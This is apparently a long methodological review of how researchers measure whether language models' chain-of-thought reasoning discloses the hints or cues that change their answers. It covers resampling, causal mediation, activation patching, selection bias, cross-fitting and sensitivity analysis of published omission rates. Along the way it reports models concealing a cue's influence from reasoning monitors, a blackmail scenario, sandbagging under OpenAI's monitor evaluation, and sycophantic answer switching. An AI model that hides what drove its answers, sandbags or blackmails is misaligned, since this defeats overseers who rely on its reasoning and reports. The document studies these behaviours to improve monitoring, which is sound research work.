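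The same study found a similar pattern with job applications. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names chosen to suggest gender and ethnicity. Even the most influential kinds of sentence changed the rate of "yes" by less than eight points. But the sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to push the decision in the direction of the overall bias (a correlation of 0.25). On average, a regression attributed 77.5% of the name's effect to which sentences appeared, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. Regression gives weaker causal evidence than resampling does.

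Editing the reasoning by hand is a poor substitute for resampling. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, inserting sentences that the researchers wrote or borrowed from elsewhere changed its behaviour little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at the same point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Models also often restated an idea after the researchers had removed it, so redundant causes can hide an effect in this way too. An unchanged answer after a hand-made edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited step was unimportant.

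### Through the text or around it

A cue can affect the answer by changing the model's chain of thought, or it can act directly when the model rereads the prompt as it answers. Zaman and Srivastava separate these routes with causal mediation analysis. They generate one chain of thought with the cue and one without it, pair each chain with each prompt, and measure the probability that the model gives to the cued answer in each pairing.

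Invented numbers for the blood-cell question show how this works:

| | Reasoning written without the line | Reasoning written with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's line absent | 5% | 70% |
| Professor's line present | 15% | 90% |

*Probability of answering B.*

The direct effect is the change when the researcher adds the line but keeps the uncued reasoning, here 15% − 5%, or 10 points. The indirect effect is the change when the researcher leaves the line out but swaps in the cued reasoning, here 70% − 5%, or 65 points. These add up to 75 points, but the total effect is 85. The other 10 points appear only when the line and the reasoning written under it are both present.

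Zaman and Srivastava tested two small Llama models and Gemma-3-4B on OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy, three sets of multi-step reasoning questions. They repeated part of the work on Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. Their cues were a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares in worked examples.

With the professor cue, the indirect effect on the cued answer was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, although the reasoning didn't disclose the cue. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size, but the direct effect was significantly larger for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata cue, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. For Qwen-3-32B with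 the metadata cue, the indirect effect was negative on both datasets tested, so the reasoning written under the cue made the cued answer less likely.

They take a positive indirect effect as evidence that the reasoning isn't purely a rationalisation. The effect shows that the text can move the answer, but a rationalisation could do that too. A model might settle on B as soon as it reads the professor's opinion and then write an argument ending in "so the answer is B". That argument would probably also produce B if it were pasted under the uncued prompt. The split also doesn't show that the cue caused the difference between the two texts. When an answer has switched, the two texts usually argue for different options, and swapping them would move the answer even if some harmless change to the prompt had produced the new argument.

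*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) deals with the first problem by choosing cases that the model almost never gets right without reasoning. In one task, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid patients from a list of clinical details. On the chosen cases, the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately, so it could hardly have settled on that diagnosis before it began to write.

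For each case, the researchers sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with a given detail in the prompt and the same number without it. The patient's sex accounted for at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an item labelled "query on thyroxine" for at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either detail as an influence.

To trace how the detail influenced the answer, they took reasoning written without it and located the point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. They then added the detail to the prompt, kept the reasoning's internal state unchanged, and made the model answer. This direct effect was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine item, so most of the influence seems to have gone through reasoning that didn't report it. The test may somewhat understate the direct effect, since the detail has to overturn an answer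 the model has already settled on. But the basic finding fits *Thought Branches* well, and it comes from ordinary facts about a patient instead of a planted hint.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

If a cue affects a model's answer by changing its chain of thought, the chain of thought can be part of how the model reached that answer without mentioning the cue. Zaman and Srivastava consider such a chain of thought incomplete rather than unfaithful.

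To test that reading, they gave the model more chances to mention the cue. They sampled each question 128 times, kept the runs that gave the cued answer, and calculated the probability that at least one of k such runs discloses the cue. If n runs gave the cued answer and c of them disclosed the cue, this is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With the professor cue and k = 16, Gemma's score averaged close to 90%, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square cues, the scores of all three hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the steep curve as a sign of incomplete wording and the flat ones as true unfaithfulness. They argue that if the model were only occasionally faithful, the curves should rise similarly for every cue.

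But the score can never fall as k grows, and different rates of disclosure are enough to produce both shapes. Their counts for Gemma in the ordinary single-run test, added up over the three datasets, give the following:

| Cue | Switches that disclosed the cue | Expected chance of at least one disclosure in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 324 of 1,821 (18%) | 96% |
| Metadata | 15 of 2,927 (0.5%) | 8% |
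| Black squares | 1 of 162 (0.6%) | 9% |

The last column assumes that every run discloses the cue independently at the single-run rate. That assumption predicts one steep curve and two nearly flat ones, so the curves don't show why some runs didn't disclose the cue. Repeated sampling does show that Gemma can credit the professor, but a user who gets only one response will usually not see the professor credited.

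The judge's errors add further doubt. On 100 human-labeled examples, it found only 31% of the real disclosures, and only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real. It wrongly flagged about 11% of the silent runs. If those errors were independent, a model that never disclosed would score 84% at k = 16. The flat curves suggest the judge did not wrongly flag runs this often for every cue, but false flags may have inflated the professor curve. The mediation results are less affected, since that analysis seems to have used only reasoning without any words from the hint.

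Zaman and Srivastava also replaced chains of thought that didn't mention the cue with three dots, and counted a chain as faithful if the answer then changed. The share that passed was 72% for Qwen-3-32B with black squares on OpenbookQA, and zero out of 83 for Gemma with the professor cue on StrategyQA. Passing shows that the answer depended on the text, which is a separate question from whether the text reports the cue.

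In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) report that, on questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 54.3%. But when they stopped each model from reading its reasoning as it answered, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less. Judging the models' openness by how much their answers depended on their reasoning would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

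Jia and colleagues treat completeness as one requirement of faithfulness, so they do not consider incompleteness harmless. A typical failure is a hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Formally, a chain of thought is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer for someone who has already read the chain of thought.

That definition has a gap when the reasoning is nudged. If the professor's line affects the answer only through the reasoning text, anyone who reads that text can predict B, and seeing the prompt doesn't improve the prediction. The chain is then complete by the formal measure, even though it never mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that an observer can predict the answer from reasoning that omits the cue.

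Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to predict. The argument from the red-cell count may accurately describe part of how the model reached B, and may be enough to predict B in this run. But if the professor's line was decisive, a reader who trusts the argument will also expect B when nobody mentions a professor, and will be wrong. Calling the account incomplete doesn't solve this problem, because the missing influence could be minor or could be the one that decided the answer.

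### Copying internal states

Written reasoning may not show where a cue acts, so some researchers look inside the network. Zaman and Srivastava translated intermediate states into the words that scored highest for each state. "Stanford" or "professor" ranked among the top five at some points in reasoning that never used those words, for example near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. This suggests the cue was still active, but it doesn't show that these states affected the answer.

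Activation patching tests this by changing the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each position in the text. The researcher runs the model without the cue and saves its activations. During a run with the cue, the researcher overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones and checks whether the model goes back to the answer it gave without the cue.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as *Thought Branches*. One question was about a passage in which Pope Urban II discussed Jerusalem. The model correctly linked the passage to pilgrimage, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Out of 398 questions, the professor's opinion changed 48 answers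 from the correct option to the wrong one the professor favoured.

They measured restoration, the share of the lost preference for the correct answer that patching recovers:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

This R is unrelated to the attributable share. The margin m is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the hinted one, and they clip R to lie between 0 and 1. If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, R is 0.5 and the model prefers the correct answer again. If the margins are instead 1, −5 and −2, R is also 0.5, but the model still prefers the hinted answer.

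It would be evidence for a specific mechanism if patching a small set of activations restored the answer in cases the hint changed, and did so more than in control cases where the answer stayed the same. Li and colleagues ran seven such tests. Only one, a search over six layers and the last 24 positions of the input, found more restoration in the changed cases. That difference disappeared when they patched the selected places together and when they tested on cases they hadn't used to select those places.

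This failure does not show that the hint had no effect. If its influence builds up over many sentences, as *Thought Branches* suggests, it may not be confined to any one small part of the reasoning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) found a similar result in a much smaller model solving arithmetic word problems. They copied activations from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it. Changing one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) had no meaningful effect, but changing a larger set together moved the output towards that of the runs with reasoning.

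Even a successful patch might not show that the cue caused the answer. An activation copied from an uncued run just before its answer may already encode the answer A. Pasting it into the cued run could then restore A regardless of why that run had ended in B, even if the reason was chance.

Li and colleagues also asked whether the reasoning mentioned the professor more often when patching restored more of the answer. They looked at 32 chains of thought, 11 from changed cases and 21 from controls, and left out two with ambiguous wording. Across the remaining 30, the correlation between mentioning the professor and restoration was 0.006. It would be easy to conclude that what the model discloses is unrelated to what happens inside it, but the data can't support that:

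- With 30 cases, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.35 and 0.37.
- Only nine of the 30 were changed cases. Among those, the correlation was 0.577, with a plausible range from about −0.14 to 0.90. Among the controls, it was negative.
- The researchers had selected all 32 for restoration of at least 0.5. Since the score stops at 1, only the upper half of the scale was left to compare.
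- Restoration measures how much of a gap the patch closes, and the size of the gap varies between cases. A high score doesn't mean that the hint had a strong influence.

Li and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and leave open whether the reasoning is faithful. A useful repeat would need many more changed cases, chosen without regard to restoration.

### Every intervention makes a new run

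All of these methods answer a "what if" question by creating a run that differs from the original. When a researcher pastes half a chain of thought under a new prompt, the model writes a new second half. Swapping chains pairs a prompt with reasoning the model wrote for a different prompt, and patching can put the network into a state that neither prompt would produce. Such runs can show that a piece of text or an internal state is able to change the answer, but researchers still have to infer whether it did so in the original run. The original answer may have had another cause that the intervention left in place or replaced.

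Bürger and colleagues explain why even a close reading of one chain of thought can't establish whether the cue influenced the answer. Two cued runs with different random seeds can contain word-for-word identical reasoning. If a researcher reruns both without the cue and keeps each run's seed, one answer may change while the other stays the same. A researcher who tests for influence by looking for changed answers would then classify only one of the runs as influenced, even though their reasoning is identical. Bürger and colleagues therefore report influence only as a rate over many runs and do not label individual chains of thought.

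## What happens when only changed answers are counted

Even researchers who report only rates have to decide which answers to count. Most cue studies count only the answers that changed, which is reasonable because an unchanged answer gives no sign that the cue had an effect. But whether an answer changes is a result of the experiment, so selecting cases this way affects what the remaining cases can show.

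The researcher decides which prompts contain the cue, so the cued and uncued runs on a question differ systematically only in the cue. This is no longer true once the researcher discards pairs of runs based on how the model answered. The remaining pairs come from questions on which this model happened to give one particular answer without this cue and another with it.

### Which questions produce switches

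Suppose a cue raises the rate of the cued answer from p0 = 2% to p1 = 12% on one question, and from 50% to 60% on another. The total effect is 10 percentage points on both questions, but the chance of a switch, (1 − p0) × p1, is about 12% on the first and 30% on the second, where the model was unsure. The second question therefore contributes about two and a half times as many switches.

Uncertainty can also make a model easier to sway. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's answer to each question 50 or 100 times before applying any pressure, and counted the model as certain if every sample gave the same answer. The model then chose among four options, and a simulated user suggested a fifth, wrong one. Averaged over seven models, the rate of switching to the user's suggestion was 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points higher on uncertain questions, depending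 on the subject. This didn't hold everywhere. For example, Olmo 3.1 32B switched at nearly the same rate on certain and uncertain questions in two of the four question sets.

For the economics questions, the published rates also imply how many of the switches came from uncertain questions:

| Model | Switch rate when certain | Switch rate when uncertain | Share of questions that were uncertain | Share of switches from uncertain questions |
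|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 29.1% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10% | 30% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6% | 12.4% | 32% | 51% |

*The last two columns are approximate, because they rest on rounded rates.*

These figures may not apply exactly to hints in the original prompt, because they come from pushback in a second turn. But they show that uncertain questions can make up a far larger share of the switches than of the full set, and that this share varies a great deal between models.

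A different mixture of switches can by itself produce a difference in omission rates. Suppose two models both disclose the cue in 80% of switches on questions they were certain about and in 30% of switches on the others, where it is easier to find an independent argument for the cued option. If one model has Gemma's mixture of switches and the other has Olmo's, their omission rates are 24% and 46%. This gap would appear even if the cue had decided every answer.

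The kept sets also differ in size between models. Across the 12 models that Young tested, the average switch rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. On 498 questions, that is roughly 100 switches per cue for MiniMax-M2.5 and 220 for Qwen3.5-27B, and the two sets could have no questions in common. Within one model, the kept questions can also differ from cue to cue. In Chua and Evans's study, the switch rate of Gemini's reasoning model ranged from 2.2% to 30.9% depending on the cue.

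Giving every model the same questions only partly helps. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, followed one model family, OLMo-3, through four stages of training on the same 100 questions, with 20 runs per question. The share of runs that followed a wrong hint fell from 19% after supervised fine-tuning to 15% after the next stage, which trains on preferences between responses. Among the runs that followed the hint, the share that concealed it rose from 43% to 57%, after a correction for the base rate. But the concealment rate covers only those runs, about 380 at the first of these stages and 300 at the second, and they may come from different questions among the 100. Dhoot and colleagues also read transcripts in which the later model reworked its derivation to reach the hinted answer, so the change in behaviour is probably real,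 though its size is less certain.

Another part of the study used only questions that a model could usually answer correctly without a hint. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints, which it had to decode by calculation, about half as often as before, but it followed simple hints about as often as before. The choice of questions can therefore change the comparison between two cues as well as between two models.

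Selecting only examples where the answer changed can also mislead anyone who trains a detector. Angdembay and colleagues took their hint-induced examples from problems the model had failed without help, and their examples of genuine reasoning from problems it had solved. A detector could therefore learn to recognise hard problems instead of hidden hints, a limitation they acknowledge. This risk is serious because, on a separate benchmark with human labels, simply checking whether an answer was wrong identified unfaithful reasoning at least as well as any of the purpose-built algorithmic measures they tested.

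### The wanted runs and the observed runs

A study of concealment is about runs in which the cue decided the answer, but the researcher can observe only runs that are part of a switch. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) provide a general way to describe this mismatch. They group cases by the pair of outcomes each would have with and without treatment, and call these groups principal strata.

*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* (2026) applies the idea to a trial of telecare for older people. The trial's four groups match the four kinds of run on the blood-cell question, where the professor's line raises the share of runs in which the model answers B from 30% to 60%. The last column is based on the assumption that the line never stops the model from answering B when it otherwise would.

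| Person in the trial | Run in the cue study | Runs in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives only with telecare | Gives B only with the professor's line | 30 |
| Survives either way | Gives B either way | 30 |
| Survives only without telecare | Gives B only without the line | 0 |
| Dies either way | Never gives B | 40 |

Treatment doesn't change which stratum a person belongs to, so comparing treated and untreated people within one stratum gives a causal effect. Grouping people by observed outcome mixes the strata. People who survive with telecare include those it saved and those who would have survived anyway. Similarly, B answers given with the line include those the line decided and those it didn't.

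Each run in a switch can come from more than one stratum. With these rates, 42 of every 100 pairs are switches. In 21 of them, the line decided the cued run's answer. In another 9, the cued run would have given B anyway, and the line could have changed only the uncued run's answer. In the remaining 12, the cued run would give B with or without the line, and the uncued run would never give B. A judge who reads the 42 chains of thought sees no label showing which group each one came from.

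### Effects that look large by luck

A researcher can sample answers to each question repeatedly, estimate the cue's total effect on that question, and keep the questions where the cue seems to work, instead of selecting individual switches. But the estimates are noisy, so this method tends to keep questions where the noise happened to be large and positive.

Guan and colleagues describe the problem in the April 2026 post that accompanied OpenAI's release of its evaluations. Their scoring method is meaningless for questions where the cue does not make the cued answer more likely, so they originally kept every question with a positive observed effect. They run each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it. If the cue has no effect and the model gives the cued answer in 30% of runs, there is still about a 44% chance that the cued answer will appear more often in the runs with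 the cue. When it does, the apparent effect averages 11 percentage points, and the cue seems to have decided nearly 30% of the cued answers.

Guan and colleagues simulated two situations. In the first, the cue had no effect on any question, so a filter that knew the truth would keep none, but the original rule kept nearly half. In the second, the cue had a large effect on 10% of questions and none on the rest. For 1,000 questions with a base rate of 30%, the original rule would keep almost all of the 100 where the cue worked, along with about 400 of the 900 where it did nothing. Four out of five questions used for the final score would then contain no effect to detect.

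An obvious remedy is to require statistical significance. The researcher keeps a question only if

observed effect > 1.96 × standard error

where the standard error measures how much the observed effect would typically vary from one set of runs to another. With n runs in each condition, it is √[(p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1))/n]. Only about one in 40 questions with no true effect should pass, which would leave a little over 20 of the 900.

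The observed effects on the questions that pass, however, will be exaggerated. Suppose a cue really raises the rate from 30% to 40%. With 30 runs in each condition, the standard error is about 12 points, so the question typically passes only if the observed effect reaches about 23 points. When it passes, the observed effect is therefore almost always more than twice the true one. This is the winner's curse, and adding more questions does not remove it, because the same threshold distorts each one.

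### Selecting on some runs and measuring on others

Guan and colleagues' solution is cross-fitting, which uses different runs for selection and measurement:

1. Randomly split the runs in each condition 60/40, so that 18 go into a selection set and 12 into a measurement set.
2. Calculate the effect and its standard error in the selection set, and keep the question if the effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
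3. For a question that passes, calculate the score from the measurement set, provided that the effect there is also positive.
4. Average the scores over the questions that remain.

Chance results in the selection set can still let a useless question through, but they don't raise the effect measured in the other set, because the two sets share no runs.

Filtering on fewer runs misses more real effects. If a cue raises the rate from 30% to 50%, the question passes a little over a third of the time when the filter uses all 30 runs, but only about a quarter of the time when it uses 18. The 12 measurement runs then give a very rough estimate of the effect. The requirement in step 3 also brings back some of the bias. For a useless cue with a base rate of 30%, positive measured effects average about 18 points with 12 runs per condition, compared with 11 points with 30. This bias matters less than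 under the original rule because only about 1% of questions with useless cues pass both steps, but the measured effects of weak cues will still be too high.

Changing the filter overturned one of OpenAI's own results. In its sandbagging evaluation, the prompt gives a model reason to answer incorrectly on purpose, and a monitor reads the reasoning for signs of this. During one large reinforcement learning run, the score fell at later training steps, as if the model had begun to hide what it was doing, but the average effect of the prompt also fell towards zero. Guan and colleagues inspected the responses and found that many of the later wrong answers came from questions where the prompt had little effect, and often weren't the wrong answer the prompt had hinted at. The model was mostly making ordinary mistakes, so there was no sandbagging in its reasoning for the monitor to find.

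With cross-fitting, fewer than 10% of the questions passed the filter from about step 600 onwards, too few for OpenAI to report a score. Guan and colleagues conclude that selection produced the apparent decline. But because the prompt rarely caused sandbagging after step 600, the evaluation could no longer measure whether the reasoning stayed equally open.

Not every paper has adopted the change. *OwlSight* (October 2026) includes every case with a positive estimated effect, without further testing whether the effect is real.

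### An exaggerated effect overstates omission

The sandbagging score fell because it is the share of answers that the monitor flags divided by the attributable share, R. An exaggerated effect raises R, so the model has to disclose the cue more often to get the same score.

In the blood-cell example, the true rates of 30% and 60% make R 50%. Suppose the model discloses the professor's influence in 60% of its B answers, which is more than the minimum and earns a full score. Now suppose that, by chance, the model answers B in 6 of 30 uncued runs and 20 of 30 cued runs. R then appears to be 70% (14/20), and the score falls to 0.86. The model seems to have left the cue out of at least 14% of the answers that the cue decided, although the true rates are consistent with it having left out none.

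Inflating R also makes the result look more precise. With the true R, the omission rate among decided answers could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, but with the inflated R, the range appears to be 14% to 57%. Selection on the same runs moves the bounds closer together, so a study that reports both of Fu and colleagues' bounds needs the same protection as one that reports only the score.

Counting single switches is the extreme version of this error. A researcher who assumes the cue decided every switched answer has in effect set R to 100% and expects a disclosure every time.

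### How few questions survive

Filtering properly can leave very little data. An August 2026 critique of OpenAI's evaluations applied the cross-fitting filter to three reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from GPQA, AIME (a mathematics competition for school students) and MATH (a larger set of competition problems). The critics resampled the runs with replacement 100 times and applied the filter to each sample.

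| Questions | Model size | Average share that passed | Passed in every draw | Passed in some draws | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (90) | 7B | 20% | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| | 14B | 19% | 7 | 21 | 62 |
| | 32B | 24% | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| GPQA (445) | 7B | 17% | 24 | 169 | 252 |
| | 14B | 16% | 31 | 126 | 288 |
| | 32B | 16% | 26 | 130 | 289 |
| MATH (500) | 7B | 5% | 2 | 61 | 437 |
| | 14B | 3% | 4 | 35 | 461 |
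| | 32B | 3% | 6 | 33 | 461 |

On MATH, all three models fall below OpenAI's 10% threshold, so there would be no score to report. GPQA meets the threshold, but which of its questions count depends largely on which runs the researcher happened to sample. For the smallest model, about 76 questions count in an average draw of runs. Only 24 of them count in every draw, and the other 52 or so vary from draw to draw within a pool of 169.

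A stronger cue would make more questions eligible, but a cue that is strong for one model may be weak for another. The three models on GPQA keep almost the same share of questions, but not necessarily the same questions. If eligibility for one model were unrelated to eligibility for another, two models that each keep 16% of 445 questions would have about 11 in common. The true overlap is probably larger, because some questions are hard for every model, but comparing models only on shared questions may still leave too few to distinguish them.

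Another option is to sort the questions into bands by base rate and effect size, measured on separate runs, and compare models within each band. Giving every band the same weight for each model would stop a model's omission rate from depending on how many uncertain questions it contributed. This method also needs enough questions in every band, and two questions in the same band can still differ in other ways.

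### A formula for the effect of a filter

Some studies keep only the cases a model answered correctly, rather than those where it switched answers, and the same arithmetic applies. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gave models arithmetic problems built from linked operations and, separately, a version of each problem with one intermediate value replaced. Let C be 1 if the model solved the original problem and 0 if it didn't. Let A be 1 if it gave the new correct answer to the edited version and 0 if it didn't. Pan and Pan take A = 1 as a sign that the model follows the steps.

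Among all problems, the average of A is E[A]. Among those the model originally solved, it is E[AC]/E[C], since AC is 1 only when both are 1. The difference between them is

gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C])/E[C] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if the model tends to succeed on both versions of the same problem. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, the filter would make no difference. The formula holds regardless of how the model works.

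Pan and Pan's main test used 1,000 problems and the model GLM-5.3:

| | Followed the edit | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The model followed the edit on 50.7% of all problems and on 58.1% (299/515) of those it had solved. Counting only the solved problems therefore raised the rate by 7.4 points, with a plausible range of 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the two smallest could be noise.

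Part of the gap arises because the filter keeps easier problems more often. Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that could be edited, then split the covariance into between-group and within-group parts. For GLM-5.3, the between-group part was 3.15 points, or 42.8% of the gap, and the within-group part was 4.21 points. They do not claim that difficulty caused 42.8% of the gap. The between-group share fell to 26.6% when the same problems were grouped by how far the edit moved the answer, and the number of operations is a crude measure of difficulty. The model followed the edit more often on problems with eleven operations than on those with three.

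A positive gap is unsurprising because the edited problem was a separate prompt. Following the edit meant solving a second, closely related problem, and a model that can solve one will often solve the other. This doesn't affect the formula, but the 7.4 points don't indicate how large the gap would be in a cue study. Counting only solved problems could also reverse which of two models scores higher. In a constructed example, one model scores 45% and another 70% on all problems, but 50% and 31% on those they solved. That example requires models to reach correct answers through a shortcut, which Pan and Pan did not detect in their main tests.

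### Why counting every answer does not help

Pan and Pan recommend using all the answers whenever the measure makes sense for all of them. Their review of 18 papers lists Chen and colleagues' hint study as one that selects switches, and the formula carries over to it directly. Let D be 1 if a cued run discloses the cue and S be 1 if its answer is part of a switch:

disclosure rate among switches − disclosure rate among all cued runs = Cov(D, S)/P(S = 1)

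Suppose a study has 1,000 pairs of runs, and the answer switches in 200 of them. The model discloses the cue in 120 of the switches and in 80 of the other 800 cued runs, so the disclosure rate is 60% among switches and 20% overall. The covariance between switching and disclosure is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.08, and dividing it by the switch rate of 0.2 gives the 40-point gap between the two disclosure rates. Counting every cued run instead of only the switches would raise the omission rate from 40% to 80%.

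The higher, overall omission rate would be a worse measure of concealment. In most of the 800 unchanged pairs, the cue probably had little effect on the model's answer, so a chain of thought that credited the cue would usually be wrong. The overall rate would also penalise a model for following fewer cues. If only 100 answers switched and the disclosure rates in the two groups stayed at 60% and 10%, the overall omission rate would rise from 80% to 85%, even though the model disclosed the cues it followed just as often.

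Pan and Pan can drop their filter because every arithmetic problem has a right answer after the edit, including the problems the model first got wrong. But a model can disclose a decisive cue only when the cue decided its answer. Similarly, medical researchers can compare quality of life with and without treatment only for people who would be alive in both cases, and adding the dead to the average would not remove this selection.

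What a cue study needs is the disclosure rate among the answers that the cue decided. Let U be 1 if the cue decided a cued answer and 0 if it did not. Within the cued answers, the same formula gives

disclosure rate among decided answers − disclosure rate among all cued answers = Cov(D, U)/P(U = 1)

If disclosure is unrelated to whether the cue was decisive, the covariance is zero and the measured rate is right. But nobody can calculate the covariance without observing U, which is impossible, so the measured rate can be wrong by as much as the bounds on causal recall allow.

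A low base rate keeps this error small because it makes U nearly constant. If a cue raises the rate from 2% to 60%, the error in a measured disclosure rate of 50% is less than two points. A researcher can use one set of runs to find questions with a low base rate, then measure disclosure on those questions in another set, counting every cued answer whether or not it was part of a switch.

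## How far published omission rates can be trusted

For *Lie to Me*, a March 2026 study of 12 openly available models, Young asked each model each uncued question only once, so the study doesn't directly measure how often answers change by chance. But it gives the number of switches for each model and each cue, and each model's accuracy without a cue. These figures are enough to work out how much chance could matter.

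### Twelve models and six cues

The 498 questions consist of 300 from MMLU and the 198 of GPQA-Diamond. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random and pointed all six cues at it. One cue only moved that option to the top of the list. The other five added text:

- a Stanford professor's opinion, with a remark that the question has a well-established answer
- a claim that the model itself had chosen the option in an earlier conversation
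- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a note on which answer the automated grader expects
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access, with an instruction to use it

The models' average switch rates ranged from 20.2% to 44.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they disclosed the cue in 69.7% of switches overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The disclosure rates cover 10,276 switches, all from the five written cues. Reordering the options produced another 186 switches, which Young left out because that cue adds no text for a model to acknowledge.

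Those 186 switches are the closest thing the study has to a control for chance switching. They make up 3.1% of the 5,976 runs with reordered options, which is within Chua and Evans's background range of 1% to 5%. Reordering is only a rough control, because a model biased toward the first option would choose the cued answer more often, and a paragraph of added text might change answers more often than reordering does. The last column of the table gives the disclosure rates that would result if each written cue's switches included 186 chance switches, none of which disclosed the cue.

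| Cue | Switches | Share of cued runs | Disclosed | Disclosed, without 186 silent chance switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 54% | 79.4% | 84% |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 47% | 77.7% | 83% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 34% | 53.9% | 59% |
| Metadata answer key | 1,531 | 26% | 69.9% | 80% |
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 11% | 35.5% | 50% |

The cue with the lowest disclosure rate is also the weakest. Young suggests that social pressure, such as an expert's opinion or the model's own earlier answer, is harder for models to acknowledge than rule-breaking. Chance may explain some of this pattern. The gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 44 points to 34 after the adjustment, but the two social cues still have the lowest rates.

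### A sensitivity analysis

Because Young chose the cued option at random from the wrong ones, a model's accuracy gives its average base rate. An uncued answer is wrong with probability 1 − accuracy, and on average one wrong answer in three will be the cued option:

average p0 = (1 − accuracy) / 3

Seed-1.6-Flash, the model with the lowest disclosure rate, got 71.8% of the questions right, so its average base rate is about 9.4%. The number of chance switches depends on how the base rate varies across questions. If Seed always gives the same answer to a given question, the base rate is 1 on some questions and 0 on the others, and there are no chance switches. Chance switches are most common if the base rate is 9.4% on every question, in which case they would occur in 8.5% of runs (0.094 × 0.906).

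On one question, a switch has probability (1 − p0)p1. The part that the cue must account for is (1 − p0)(p1 − p0), which is smaller by p0(1 − p0). Let c be the average of p0(1 − p0) over all questions, and s the observed switch rate. Then:

smallest share of switches that the cue decided = 1 − c/s

This share can replace R in the bounds on the omission rate. Seed switched in 612 of its 2,490 runs with a written cue, so s is 24.6%. Sonnet classified 39.7% of those switches as disclosing the cue.

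| Assumed base rate on every question | Smallest share of switches the cue decided | Omission rate among decided answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 2% | 92% | 57–66% |
| 5% | 81% | 51–75% |
| 9.4% | 65% | 39–92% |

*Sensitivity analysis for Seed-1.6-Flash. The base rates are assumptions, and the ranges leave out sampling error and mistakes by the judge.*

The bottom row is an extreme case, because no model is equally unsure of every question. If chance switches were as common as switches after reordering, the range would be 55% to 69%. The same calculation for other models, again with the most chance switches that their accuracy allows, shows which comparisons are safe:

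| Model | Average base rate | Published omission rate | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 3.0% | 10% | 2–11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% | 25% | 18–28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.1% | 32% | 25–35% |
| QwQ-32B | 7.0% | 44% | 33–52% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 10.8% | 43% | 3–73% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 9.4% | 60% | 39–92% |

Even in the extreme case, Seed omits deciding cues more often than DeepSeek-R1, and R1 more often than DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chance can't explain those differences if Sonnet's verdicts are right. But OLMo-3-7B's range overlaps with every other range in the table, because it has the lowest accuracy of the 12 models and switched fairly rarely.

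A second uncued run on each question would have let Young replace the assumption with a measurement. He could have estimated c directly by counting how often the first uncued answer missed the cued option and the second one hit it. For all 12 models, this would have taken 5,976 more runs, or 14% on top of the 41,832 he made.

### Which way each error pushes

| Error | Effect on the omission rate | Likely to be large for |
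|---|---|---|
| Chance switches that don't mention the cue | Overstates it | Weak cues, correct cues and many hard questions |
| Chance switches that mention the cue as a matter of routine | Understates it | Weak cues that models tend to bring up anyway |
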